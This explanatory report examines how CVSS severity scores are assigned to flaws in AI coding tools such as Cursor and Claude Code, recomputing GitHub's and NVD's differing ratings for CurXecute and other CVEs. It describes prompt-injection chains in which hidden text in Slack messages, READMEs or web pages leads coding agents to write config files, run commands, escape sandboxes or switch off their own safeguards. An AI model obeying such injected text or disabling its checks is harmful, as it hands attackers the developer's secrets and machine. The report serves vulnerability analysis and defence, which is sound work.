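# Judging "critical" severity ratings for vulnerabilities in AI coding tools

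## How a flaw in an AI coding tool comes to be called critical

AI coding tools are editors, command-line programs and automated services in which a language model reads and changes code and can run commands. Examples include Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q Developer. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) cites a Stack Overflow survey of 49,000 developers in which 84% used AI coding tools and 51% used them every day.

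Security researchers keep finding flaws in AI coding tools, and the public notices often give a severity rating of 9 or 10 out of 10. The number usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the organisation FIRST maintains. Its base score rates the flaw itself. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score bug reports, lists scores of 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

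Some people who work with these ratings think they describe laboratory demonstrations that real attackers seldom repeat. Others think the ratings correctly measure what an attacker could do, but that readers mistake them for forecasts. There is also the opposite complaint, that vendors rate real flaws too low or refuse to count them as flaws.

### What the tools can reach

Expel, a security monitoring firm, describes Claude Code as a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), reads local files and connects to outside services. "Agentic coding tools work within the privilege level of the developer executing them," John Cranney of the training company Secure Code Warrior told Lazzaro. On a typical machine, those privileges cover private source code, saved passwords and the keys to company servers. An attacker who takes over the tool gets the same access, so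 a bug in it can score close to the top of the severity scale.

Attackers usually get in through indirect prompt injection. They hide instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on auditing such tools, lists a flaw in the coding agent Aider that works through instructions in a project's README file, and one in Roo Code that works through comments in code the agent retrieves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data, gives attackers more ways in, because a connected chat service or issue tracker brings in text that strangers wrote. Cranney thinks no model provider has solved prompt injection, so every new input adds a possible route.

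Vendors build safeguards into AI coding tools. Workspace trust asks the user to confirm that a project folder is safe before the tool acts on its contents. Approval prompts ask before a single action, such as changing a file or running a command. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and network connections a command can reach. Many of the flaws with high ratings bypass one of these safeguards. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case in which a project folder could run commands before the trust check. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw, found by the security company Wiz, that bypasses approval in six major assistants through symlinks, which are files that point to other files. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić,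 2026) describes a weakness of sandboxes that can arise when a program outside the sandbox reads the agent's output.

### One flaw from report to headline

In the summer of 2025, a flaw in Cursor went through every stage from private report to news story and received several different ratings along the way. The research group Aim Labs found the flaw, CVE-2025-54135, and named it CurXecute. Cursor kept a settings file listing the MCP servers it should start, and it started any new entry immediately, without asking the user. Abu (2025) explains in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that an edit to this file took effect even if the user then rejected it. So if a developer had connected a service that carries text from strangers, and the model followed an instruction hidden in that text, the attacker's command ran with the developer's privileges. Aim Labs demonstrated this with a message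 in a public Slack channel.

Abu's team reported the flaw privately on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. At this point a researcher can only propose a severity. The vendor, or the bounty programme that handles its reports, reproduces the problem and assigns the rating. On some platforms, the researcher and vendor agree on the rating. Huntr, for example, is a bounty platform that publishes the agreed CVSS vector (the string of values behind the score) with the report, according to *Narratives Mislead*. The vendor can also close the report without a rating.

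The vendor then publishes an advisory, its own public notice of the flaw. In its advisory for CurXecute, which SecurityWeek quotes, Cursor said the flaw could let the agent write sensitive MCP files if "chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". An attacker therefore needed two vulnerabilities, and Cursor was accepting responsibility for one of them.

The public record is a separate document. A CVE is an identifier and record for one vulnerability, and only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can issue one. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 CNAs in 40 countries by mid-2025. Many are vendors who issue records for their own products; others are research groups, open-source projects and bounty companies. A CNA must describe the flaw but may leave out the score. For CurXecute the CNA was GitHub, which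 reserved the number on 16 July and published the record on 5 August with a score of 8.6, "high". GCVE (2025), a public database that copies these records, also shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment later that day. CISA listed no known exploitation, an attack that could not be automated, and "total" technical impact, but gave no CVSS score of its own.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, then made its own assessment, which the tracking site CVEfeed's change log in *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) dates to 25 August. NVD's analysts had GitHub's exact description, but they judged the attack easy to carry out where GitHub had judged it hard. They also differed on two other points and arrived at a score of 9.8. This made CurXecute critical, seven weeks after Cursor had merged the fix. GitHub's score remains in the same entry as NVD's.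 Second assessments like this are rarer now, because in April 2026 NIST (2026) stopped routinely adding a score where the CNA has supplied one.

Most companies learn of a flaw from a scanner, a program that checks their machines for vulnerable software, and the scanner's maker decides which score to show. Tenable, which makes the scanner Nessus, has given one flaw in Cursor three different labels. Tenable's *Cursor &lt;= 1.2.1 RCE (GHSA-4cxx-hrm3-49rm)* (2025), an alert published on 6 August, labels the flaw "high" and shows GitHub's assessment, given there as 8.5. Tenable revised the alert in September, after NVD had published its score of 9.8, but did not change the label. The alert also shows Tenable's own priority score of 6.7, or "medium". Another page on the company's website, Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), rates the flaw critical at 9.8. Nessus checks only the version number that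 Cursor reports and does not test for the flaw. The alert's description also appears to belong to a related bug, MCPoison, in which an attacker swaps the contents of a configuration the user has already approved.

News sites can call a flaw critical without anyone's approval, and their stories about CurXecute came out before the CVE record did. On 1 August, The Hacker News (2025) described it as a "high-severity" flaw with a score of 8.6, which matched what the researchers had published. By 4 August, Daily CyberSecurity had used the word "Critical" in a headline, according to the list of coverage in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-54135*. The published score was still 8.6 that day, and NVD's 9.8 came three weeks later.

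### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm a flaw would do if someone exploited it, and likelihood is the chance that someone will. Risk combines the two for a particular organisation. The CVSS base score covers only severity, so it doesn't account for known attacks or the circumstances of the organisation using the score.

CISA's entry for CurXecute lists "total" technical impact and no known exploitation, which is not a contradiction. A separate number, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), gives a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Tenable lists 0.047% for CurXecute, or about 1 in 2,100. On 19 October 2026, GCVE listed 1.81%, or about 1 in 55. The estimates differ almost fortyfold, but both pages show the same NVD base score of 9.8, as they should, because the flaw itself had not changed. Even 1.81% is higher than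 the estimate for about 78% of vulnerabilities, because attackers do not exploit most published flaws.

Risk varies even more widely, although every team sees the same 9.8 score. A team that does not use Cursor, or that installed the fixed version, is not at risk from this bug. A team on an old version with no MCP servers connected is not exposed to the attack that Aim Labs demonstrated. A team is exposed if its old copy of Cursor reads a public chat channel, an issue tracker or a customer support inbox, all of which Abu had in mind when describing the danger.

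### IDEsaster and the number of flaws

CurXecute was one bug in one product, but in December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk published a collection called IDEsaster, with more than 30 flaws found over six months. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a programmer's editor with its attached tools.) Marzouk had spent a decade in offensive security, most recently at Microsoft, according to the podcast Resilient Cyber. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 24 of the flaws had received CVE identifiers and that the affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk was most surprised that several of the attacks worked on every AI IDE tested.

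The IDEsaster attacks worked on so many products because the products share a foundation. Each attack begins with a prompt injection that gets the model to act for the attacker. The agent then does something it is allowed to do without asking, such as writing a file inside the project. That file triggers an old, legitimate editor feature that sends data out or runs a program. None of these steps has to be a bug in the ordinary sense, and the editor's features were safe enough when only a human could trigger them.

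Some of these attacks require the agent to have permission to write files automatically. The Hacker News pointed out that automatic approval is the default for files inside the project, so this requirement does little to protect anyone.

The figure of 24 CVEs is an imperfect count of flaws because it also depends on decisions about whether to issue a CVE for each one. One pattern of data theft received CVEs in Cursor, Roo Code and Junie but not in GitHub Copilot or Kiro, while for Claude Code the response was a security warning.

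Disclosures in 2026 have been just as broad. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers eight flaws that let a downloaded project run commands through seven coding agents. Smith's *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (2026) describes a class of flaws in five popular tools that lets a malicious web page steal credentials or get an agent to switch off its own safeguards. The closest thing to a running total is Expel's 2026 tally of more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 AI vendors, but most of the products it profiles are not coding tools. Langflow and n8n, for example, are for building automated workflows, and Ollama runs models on a local machine. Fifty of the CVEs belong to Anthropic's Claude, and Expel attributes all of that exposure to Claude's agentic tools, including Claude Code.

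Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts flaws that AI-written code introduced into other people's software. It had 78 CVEs for May 2025 to 24 March 2026, many of them filed under the names of Cursor or Claude Code. This count is easy to confuse with counts of flaws in the tools themselves, but it has no bearing on whether the tools are safe to run.

### Three views of the ratings

Expel argues that the alarm is greater than the danger. Its analysts found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of all the AI-related CVEs they track. Lazzaro similarly reported in December 2025 that there had been a few exploits and near-misses, but no wide-scale attack through a coding tool. The 4.2% is a rough figure, though. Expel counts published demonstrations and movements in EPSS as evidence, so the share that criminals have used may be smaller. Nine of the ten products in its table have exactly three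 exploited CVEs each, which looks more like a "top three" list than a full count. Even with better data, a lack of attacks would be evidence about likelihood, which a base score doesn't measure, so the score can be correct for a flaw that nobody ever uses.

In a Q&A titled *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, Tenable's researchers wrote that CurXecute and MCPoison could both be severe, "but it is context dependent", and explained which connections and approvals each attack relies on. Tenable's products also take context into account by showing a priority score next to the CVSS score. On this view, a high rating is a problem only when people treat it as a reason to panic. But someone still has to decide which high rating is right, and Tenable publishes both 8.5 and 9.8.

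Marzouk thinks the vendors are the ones misjudging the flaws. Makers of AI IDEs "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model", Marzouk told The Hacker News. A threat model defines which attackers, abilities and user mistakes a product is meant to withstand, so a vendor who leaves out the editor's older features has grounds to reject a report about them. Something similar happened with the Cursor flaw that let commands run before the trust check. Cursor fixed it in three days and then closed the report as "informative", Mascellino writes, a label that bounty programmes use for reports they do not accept as vulnerabilities. The quick repair suggests the flaw was real, although it may have been an easy fix to a minor weakness. The eight flaws of September 2026 are weaker evidence. Four had no patch when The Hacker News published its article, but the vendors may just as easily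 have been slow as dismissive.

Marzouk's complaint also affects how to read Expel's percentage. A flaw that a vendor rejects may never get a CVE, in which case it is missing from both the 1,250 and the 4.2%, even if someone has exploited it.

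## Recomputing the score from its parts

Anyone can check a CVSS score, because FIRST requires organisations that publish a score to publish its vector too. A reader who doubts the 9.8 for CurXecute can look up the choices recorded in the vector, change one and recalculate the score. Both scores for CurXecute use CVSS version 3.1, released in June 2019. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, and some newer flaws in Cursor have scores from that version instead.

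### Eight choices and their weights

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight metrics, and the base score is calculated from the values chosen for them. Four describe how hard the attack is, three describe the damage, and Scope records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. Every value except Scope's has a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
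|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed), High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
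| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness of data and working service the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 (for each) |

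"Adjacent" means the attacker must, for example, be on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. A security authority is any mechanism that controls access, such as an operating system or a sandbox. High damage can mean either a total loss or a small loss with serious direct consequences, such as one stolen administrator password.

FIRST combines the weights like this:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
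Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Scope is Unchanged:
  Impact     = 6.42 × ISS
  Base score = Roundup(Impact + Exploitability)

If Scope is Changed:
  Impact     = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
  Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability))
```

The score cannot go above 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. One High loss gives an impact sub-score (ISS) of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each additional loss adds less. With Scope unchanged, damage counts for more than ease of attack, because impact can add up to 5.9 points and exploitability up to 3.9.

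Roundup raises a score to the next tenth unless it is already an exact tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays at 4.0. FIRST gives programmers an exact procedure because computers store some decimals imprecisely. Many systems calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which a simple round-up would turn into 0.4.

### CurXecute scored twice

NVD's vector for CurXecute is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U, followed by High for each of the three kinds of damage. This means the attack arrives over a network, works reliably, and needs neither existing access nor the victim's help. The damage stays under one security authority.

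- ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = Roundup(5.873 + 3.887) = Roundup(9.760) = 9.8

GitHub's vector is AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N/S:C, with the same three High values for damage. Under this vector, the attack is harder because it has high complexity and requires some existing access, but the damage also crosses a security boundary. ISS is still 0.9148.

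- Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15 = 6.048
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 1.777
- Base score = Roundup(1.08 × 7.825) = Roundup(8.451) = 8.5

These figures match the sub-scores that GCVE lists for the two assessments. FIRST's formula gives 8.5, but GitHub's own record lists 8.6 for the same vector. Rounding impact and exploitability up to 6.1 and 1.8 before combining them would produce 8.6, though the record includes no explanation of the difference.

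Changing NVD's vector one or two metrics at a time shows where the points come from.

| Change to NVD's vector | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.8 |
| Attack Complexity High | 8.1 |
| Privileges Required Low | 8.8 |
| Scope Changed | 10.0 |
| Complexity High and Privileges Low | 7.5 |
| Complexity High and Scope Changed | 9.0 |
| Complexity High, Privileges Low and Scope Changed (GitHub's vector) | 8.5 |
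| User Interaction Required | 8.8 |
| Attack Vector Local | 8.4 |
| Attack Vector Local and User Interaction Required | 7.8 |
| Availability None | 9.1 |
| Integrity and Availability None | 7.5 |

Attack Complexity is the largest single difference between the two assessments, at 1.7 points. GitHub's view of how hard the attack is would have lowered the score to 7.5, but its Scope rating added one point, so the final scores are only 1.3 apart.

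FIRST's guidance on Scope seems to support NVD's choice. In the user guide for version 3.1, FIRST (2019) gives the example of a PDF reader that lets an attacker damage other files on the same computer. Scope is Unchanged there because a simple PDF reader has no access rules of its own. Cursor has such rules in its approval prompts, which is an argument for GitHub's choice. But under the guide, an escape from a program's own rules is a Scope change only if the program gives users no way to reach the rest of the machine, and Cursor lets users run shell commands.

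GitHub's "high" label also depends on rating the privileges required as Low, which is hard to reconcile with FIRST's definition. FIRST bases this metric on the access an attacker needs to the vulnerable product. Someone who posts in a Slack channel needs a Slack account but no access to the victim's copy of Cursor, which suggests a rating of None. Changing Low to None in GitHub's vector gives 8.93, which the Roundup function raises to 9.0, the lowest critical score.

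### When the victim has to open a file

An attacker can exploit some flaws in AI coding tools only if the victim downloads and opens a project. An analyst would usually score such a flaw AV:L and UI:R. Exploitability falls to 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835, impact stays at 5.873, and the total of 7.708 rounds up to 7.8. The rating drops from critical to high, even though the attacker gains the same control of the machine.

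Changing Attack Vector alone lowers the score by 1.4 points, and changing User Interaction alone lowers it by 1.0. Changing both lowers it by 2.0 rather than 2.4, partly because the formula multiplies their weights, so the second change removes fewer points than it would alone.

A file from the internet can still have a Local vector, because FIRST looks at which program receives the malicious data and which one has the flaw. The vector is Local if a browser downloads a document and a separate office program mishandles it, but Network if the flaw is in the browser or one of its extensions. A project that a developer downloads with one program and opens in Cursor resembles the office document.

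The attack vector for CurXecute is less clear, because an MCP server sits between Slack and Cursor. An analyst who treats the server as a separate program would choose Local, which would lower NVD's score to 8.4, while one who treats it as an extension of Cursor would choose Network. The second reading seems better, since the agent itself requests the text while it works.

Another rule can push a score back up. FIRST tells analysts to choose Network whenever the attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if the attacker starts on the victim's machine. Its example is an attacker who makes a local program send sensitive data to an outside server. A malicious project that steals keys this way might therefore count as a network attack, while one that deletes the developer's files would be local.

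### Why the base score looks theoretical

Critics who call these ratings theoretical are partly objecting to FIRST's rules, under which the base score covers the "reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments". The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, the FIRST working group that maintains the system, explains that "reasonable" rules out the worst case anyone could imagine. The analyst should choose a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits how people typically use the product.

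This rule can also lower a score. FIRST describes a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. The analyst should count only the leak of the password, because nobody has established that the attacker can reach a place to use it, so the score is 7.5. By the same reasoning, a coding tool that only leaks a cloud key should get 7.5, although the key might give an attacker control of a company's servers. Critics of high ratings seldom mention cases like this, where the rules may understate the danger.

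Missing information, by contrast, can raise a score. When a vendor withholds details of a flaw, NVD's analysts fill the gaps with worst-case values, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*.

#### The vulnerable configuration

FIRST also tells analysts to assume the configuration the attack needs. CVSS 3.0 let analysts count system settings towards Attack Complexity, but FIRST removed that text in version 3.1. CurXecute is therefore scored as if the developer has connected a service that carries strangers' messages. A team with no such connection has to record that itself in the environmental metrics, an optional part of CVSS for local circumstances.

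The assumed configuration must be reasonable. FIRST excludes settings that deliberately leave the target vulnerable, such as disabled security features, and settings that the vendor says nobody should use. Connecting Slack to Cursor is ordinary use of an advertised feature, so an analyst can fairly assume it when scoring CurXecute. The same reasoning does not cover an attack that works only after a developer has switched off all approval prompts against the vendor's advice. If the tool approves actions by default, however, the analyst should count them.

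#### Chained flaws

In CurXecute, an attacker needs a prompt injection before they can exploit Cursor's own flaw. FIRST's method for scoring such chains combines the easier route in with the greater damage. In its example, flaw A lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take it over, and its vector gives a score of 7.8. Flaw B lets a stranger on the internet run code with limited effects if a user helps, and its vector gives 6.3. A stranger can use B to get in and then use A to take over the machine, so the chain takes its exploitability from B and its impact from A. It scores 8.8, higher than either flaw alone.

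For CurXecute, this method takes the attack route from the prompt injection and the damage from Cursor's flaw. If the injection is reliable and needs no help from the user, the result is exactly NVD's vector, and 9.8 is correct. This is a fair way to score the whole attack, but not Cursor's mistake alone. FIRST also asks analysts to list each flaw in the chain with its own score. The public record mentions prompt injection but includes no score for it, so a reader can't tell how much of the 9.8 comes from Cursor's flaw.

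#### Whether the injection works

A language model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Under version 3.1, Attack Complexity is Low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is High if the attacker must first put measurable effort into the particular target, for instance by repeating the attack until the timing is right. An injection that works one time in ten seems to fit High, which would lower NVD's score from 9.8 to 8.1.

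FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the product's general configuration and default defences. An attacker can buy the same coding tool, practise on it and keep the wording that works. If that wording then succeeds against most victims, Attack Complexity is Low, however long the preparation took. The rating depends on how often the finished attack succeeds, which a single successful demonstration doesn't establish.

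### Whether an ordinary request is user interaction

GitHub and NVD disagreed on three metrics for CurXecute, but both chose None for User Interaction. FIRST defines this metric by whether someone other than the attacker, or a process that person started, "must participate in some manner". A coding agent normally reads a message because a developer has asked it to do something, such as summarise a channel. That request seems to meet the definition, even though the developer doesn't click on anything suspicious or approve the attack.

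With User Interaction set to Required, NVD's score drops from 9.8 to 8.8 and GitHub's from 8.5 to 8.0, so neither is critical. If the injection is also unreliable, NVD's score drops to 7.5.

The best argument for None is that the developer is only using the product as intended. Analysts scoring a mail server flaw wouldn't count people as participants just because they were using email when the server processed a malicious message. This comparison works for an agent that reads every new issue automatically, because the attacker can trigger it at will, but it is weaker when the attacker must wait for a developer to prompt the agent. For CurXecute as Aim Labs demonstrated it, Required seems to fit the specification's wording better. But version 3.1 has no value between a victim who does nothing and one who must be persuaded to act, so an analyst may reasonably think Required overstates the attack's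 difficulty.

### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) adds a middle value for user interaction, Passive, between None and Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary actions that don't override a safeguard, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Active covers deliberate steps, such as accepting a security warning before opening a file. An ordinary request to a coding agent fits Passive well, and a click on a workspace trust prompt fits Active.

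Analysts don't always apply the new values this way. In June 2026, GitHub published CVE-2026-50549, a flaw that let Cursor's agent write files outside the project folder without approval, which could cause commands to run outside the sandbox. According to the description on OpenCVE (2026), a site that tracks CVE records, the attack needs "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". The vector still has UI:N, and the score is 9.3. In FIRST's online calculator, changing UI to Passive would lower the score to 8.7, and changing it to Active would lower it to 8.6. The critical label therefore depends on treating a benign prompt as no interaction.

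The flaw's Attack Vector is also open to dispute. It is rated Network, but an AI-written analysis on OpenCVE describes an attack from the local environment or through a malicious plugin. The CVSS SIG uses an identical vector string as an example, and its score falls from 9.3 to 8.6 when the Attack Vector is Local.

#### Attack Requirements

FIRST also split Attack Complexity in two. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the old metric lowered the score by the same amount for very different obstacles, such as defeating a security technique and winning a race condition (getting the timing right between two operations). In version 4.0, Attack Complexity covers only defences that the attacker must get around. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise from how the system runs.

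Prompt injection could fall under both Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions is a defence, so an attack that has to defeat it has high complexity. The model's randomness is more like a race condition, which belongs under Attack Requirements. A connected Slack channel is harder to classify. It is a condition of the victim's setup, but FIRST still tells analysts to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, and its examples for Attack Requirements are about timing and network position rather than optional features.

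The choice has little effect on the score. In the calculator, recording either an attack requirement or high complexity lowers it from 9.3 to 9.2. Recording both lowers it no further, because FIRST places the two metrics in one group with only two levels. For critics who want the score to reflect an attack's special conditions, version 4.0 provides a more informative vector but almost the same score.

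#### Effects on other systems

Version 4.0 removed Scope. Analysts now rate the damage to the vulnerable system and the damage to any other system separately, with three metrics for each. The vector for CVE-2026-50549 has high damage to Cursor and none to any other system. If the analyst had treated the machine outside the sandbox as another system and rated the damage to it high as well, the score would have been 10.0. The older guidance gives that reading some support, since it treats a sandbox escape as a Scope change.

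#### Where the numbers come from

Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table of expert rankings. There are about 15 million possible combinations of metrics, so FIRST sorted them into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups two at a time, choosing the more severe one. It then used Elo, the method used to rate chess players, to turn their answers into a ranking. Five members of the working group marked where they thought low, medium, high and critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers.

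The older formula also rests on judgement. Experts decided how severe various combinations should be, and FIRST and the consultancy Deloitte then adjusted the formula to fit, accepting errors of up to half a point. A combination that the experts considered "high" could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. NIST (2022) notes that nobody had an objective measure of severity to test the equations against. The difference between an 8.9 and a 9.0 is much smaller than the method's margin of error, although the two scores have different labels.

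### Recording that nobody has attacked

Every score so far assumes that attackers already have a working exploit. CVSS SIG acknowledges this, and adds that only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. Version 4.0 lets the user of a score correct the assumption with a Threat metric called Exploit Maturity. FIRST gives it three substantive values:

- **Attacked** means that someone has reported an attack or attempted attack, or that tools to simplify one exist.
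- **Proof-of-Concept** means that demonstration code is public, but there are no known attacks or attack tools.
- **Unreported** means that there is no known public demonstration either.

If nobody fills in the metric, the calculator treats it as Attacked.

For the vector of CVE-2026-50549, FIRST's calculator gives 9.3 with the Exploit Maturity metric blank, 8.9 with Proof-of-Concept and 8.1 with Unreported. If there is no known exploitation, the score is therefore 8.9 when a demonstration is public and 8.1 when none is, and neither score is critical.

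The same information has less effect in version 3.1. The nearest equivalent is rating the exploit code "unproven", which multiplies the base score by 0.91. NVD's 9.8 for CurXecute becomes 8.918, which rounds up to 9.0 and stays critical. Public demonstration code gives a multiplier of 0.94 and a score of 9.3. Version 3.1 also has a multiplier of 0.95 for an official fix, which would lower the 9.3 to 8.8, but version 4.0 no longer counts fixes. FIRST strengthened the effect of threat information in version 4.0 partly in response to complaints that many base scores were too high.

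Readers rarely see the lower scores, because NVD assesses only the base metrics and leaves the Threat metric to the organisation using the score. That organisation needs evidence before it sets the metric to Unreported. CISA recorded "none" for exploitation of CVE-2026-50549 about half an hour after OpenCVE first logged the description and score, which left little time to notice an attack. FIRST recommends checking several sources of threat information and updating the metric as often as possible. A public demonstration would raise the score from 8.1 to 8.9, and one reported attack would return it to 9.3.

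## Comparing the scores different bodies gave

CurXecute is one of at least five Cursor flaws that GitHub and NVD scored differently under version 3.1. NVD's score was higher each time, and for four of the five, NVD's rating was "critical" while GitHub's was "high". Someone who sees only one score can't tell that the two bodies disagreed.

### Finding every score

A CVE record is a structured file with a separate block for each contributor. The CNA's block holds the description and usually a vector and score. CISA can add its own block, labelled "CISA-ADP". NVD keeps its scores in a separate database. Some tracking sites combine all of these, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) does for a vulnerability closely related to CurXecute.

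NVD labels its own score "Primary" and everyone else's "Secondary". These labels identify the scorer and don't mean that one score is more accurate. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page about a flaw in GitHub Copilot, lists Microsoft's score of 7.8 as "Secondary" although it shows no other official score. It also reproduces a social media post that gives the flaw 9.6.

Visitors to NVD's website can easily miss scores there. *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) opens on the panel for version 4.0, which has no assessment of CurXecute. The two scores are in the panel for version 3.1, so a hurried reader might conclude that nobody had scored the flaw.

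Other sites show only one score. For MCPoison, vuln.today's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) shows GitHub's 7.2, while cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) shows NVD's 8.8. The same site may use different scorers for different flaws. For another Cursor flaw, vuln.today's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) gives NVD's 9.8, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59944* lists 8.0 and GitHub's vector.

### Five Cursor flaws with two scores

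| Flaw | What went wrong | GitHub | NVD | Metrics that differ (GitHub's value, then NVD's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54130 | The agent could create sensitive editor settings files without approval | 7.5 | 9.8 | Complexity High, Low; Privileges Low, None |
| CVE-2025-54135 (CurXecute) | The agent could create an MCP settings file without approval | 8.5 | 9.8 | Complexity High, Low; Privileges Low, None; Scope Changed, Unchanged |
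| CVE-2025-54136 (MCPoison) | An attacker could alter an MCP configuration after the user had approved it | 7.2 | 8.8 | Privileges High, Low |
| CVE-2025-59944 | A check on protected files failed on file systems that ignore letter case | 8.0 | 9.8 | Complexity High, Low; Privileges Low, None; Interaction Required, None; Scope Changed, Unchanged |
| CVE-2026-26268 | The agent could write Git settings that later ran commands outside the sandbox | 8.0 | 9.9 | Complexity High, Low; Privileges High, Low |

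The table includes these flaws because their scores differ, so it can't show how often the two bodies disagree. For CVE-2025-59944, readers can work out NVD's metric choices from its score, because only one version 3.1 vector produces 9.8.

GitHub issued all five records, but it cites Cursor's own advisories, at least in the records that GCVE reproduces in full. GitHub's scores may therefore reflect Cursor's view.

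GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) lists two scores for the same vector, 8.1 in GitHub's record and 8.0 in NVD's data. Early rounding would produce GitHub's 8.1, and it would also explain GitHub's 8.6 for CurXecute.

### Which scores fit the definitions

Four of the five attacks begin with a prompt injection. In all four, GitHub rated the complexity High and NVD rated it Low. In all five cases, GitHub also assumed the attacker needed more existing access than NVD did. GitHub seems to have treated the injection, or access to a shared project, as an obstacle that should lower the score. NVD often gave that obstacle less weight or none.

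NVD's value of "None" for privileges required fits the definition better for three of the flaws (CurXecute, CVE-2025-54130 and CVE-2025-59944), because the attacker needs no access to the victim's copy of Cursor.

The correct rating for attack complexity is less clear. Two of these attacks work only if a particular settings file doesn't already exist, and CVE-2025-59944 needs a particular kind of file system. Neither condition justifies a rating of High, because both are reasonable configurations that an analyst should assume. Only unreliable injection could justify GitHub's choice, and the records don't include how often the injection works.

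Whether CVE-2025-54130 is critical depends on that missing evidence. Replacing only GitHub's privileges rating with NVD's raises GitHub's score from 7.5 to 8.1, and replacing only its complexity rating raises it to 8.8, so the flaw is critical only if NVD is right about both.

MCPoison doesn't fit the definitions well. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker needs permission to change a shared project that the victim uses, or a way to alter files on the victim's machine. GitHub rated the privileges required as High, and NVD rated them as Low. NVD's rating looks closer, because FIRST reserves High for significant control, such as an administrator's, and ordinary contributors often have permission to change a project.

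But the metric measures access to Cursor itself, not to a shared project. A strict analyst could therefore choose None and score the vulnerability 9.8, even though the most likely attacker is a colleague or someone using a colleague's account. The victim must also have approved the original, harmless configuration. Neither body counted this approval as user interaction. Counting it would lower NVD's score to 8.0.

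#### Scorers who disagree with themselves

GitHub published CurXecute and CVE-2025-54130 on the same day, with descriptions that differ mainly in the type of settings file. It rated Scope as Changed for CurXecute and Unchanged for CVE-2025-54130. That difference alone explains why GitHub scored CurXecute 8.5 and the other 7.5.

NVD has been inconsistent about sandbox escapes. It rated Scope as Changed for CVE-2026-26268 in Cursor and for a sandbox escape in Claude Code, which has a score of 10.0 in Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026). But Akaoma's *CVE-2026-50549 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) shows that NVD chose Unchanged for CVE-2026-50549, the Cursor flaw from June 2026 that could also cause commands to run outside the sandbox.

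NVD's ratings of the privileges required for the sandbox escapes also vary, with None for Claude Code and Low for Cursor. The Claude Code flaw needs malicious code already running inside the sandbox, and the Cursor flaw needs an agent that an attacker has taken over. Low makes sense if an analyst scores only the escape, and None makes sense if they score the whole attack from the outside. The difference changes the score by only a tenth of a point here, but it shows that NVD doesn't always begin scoring at the same point in an attack.

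### Claude Code, Copilot and Codex

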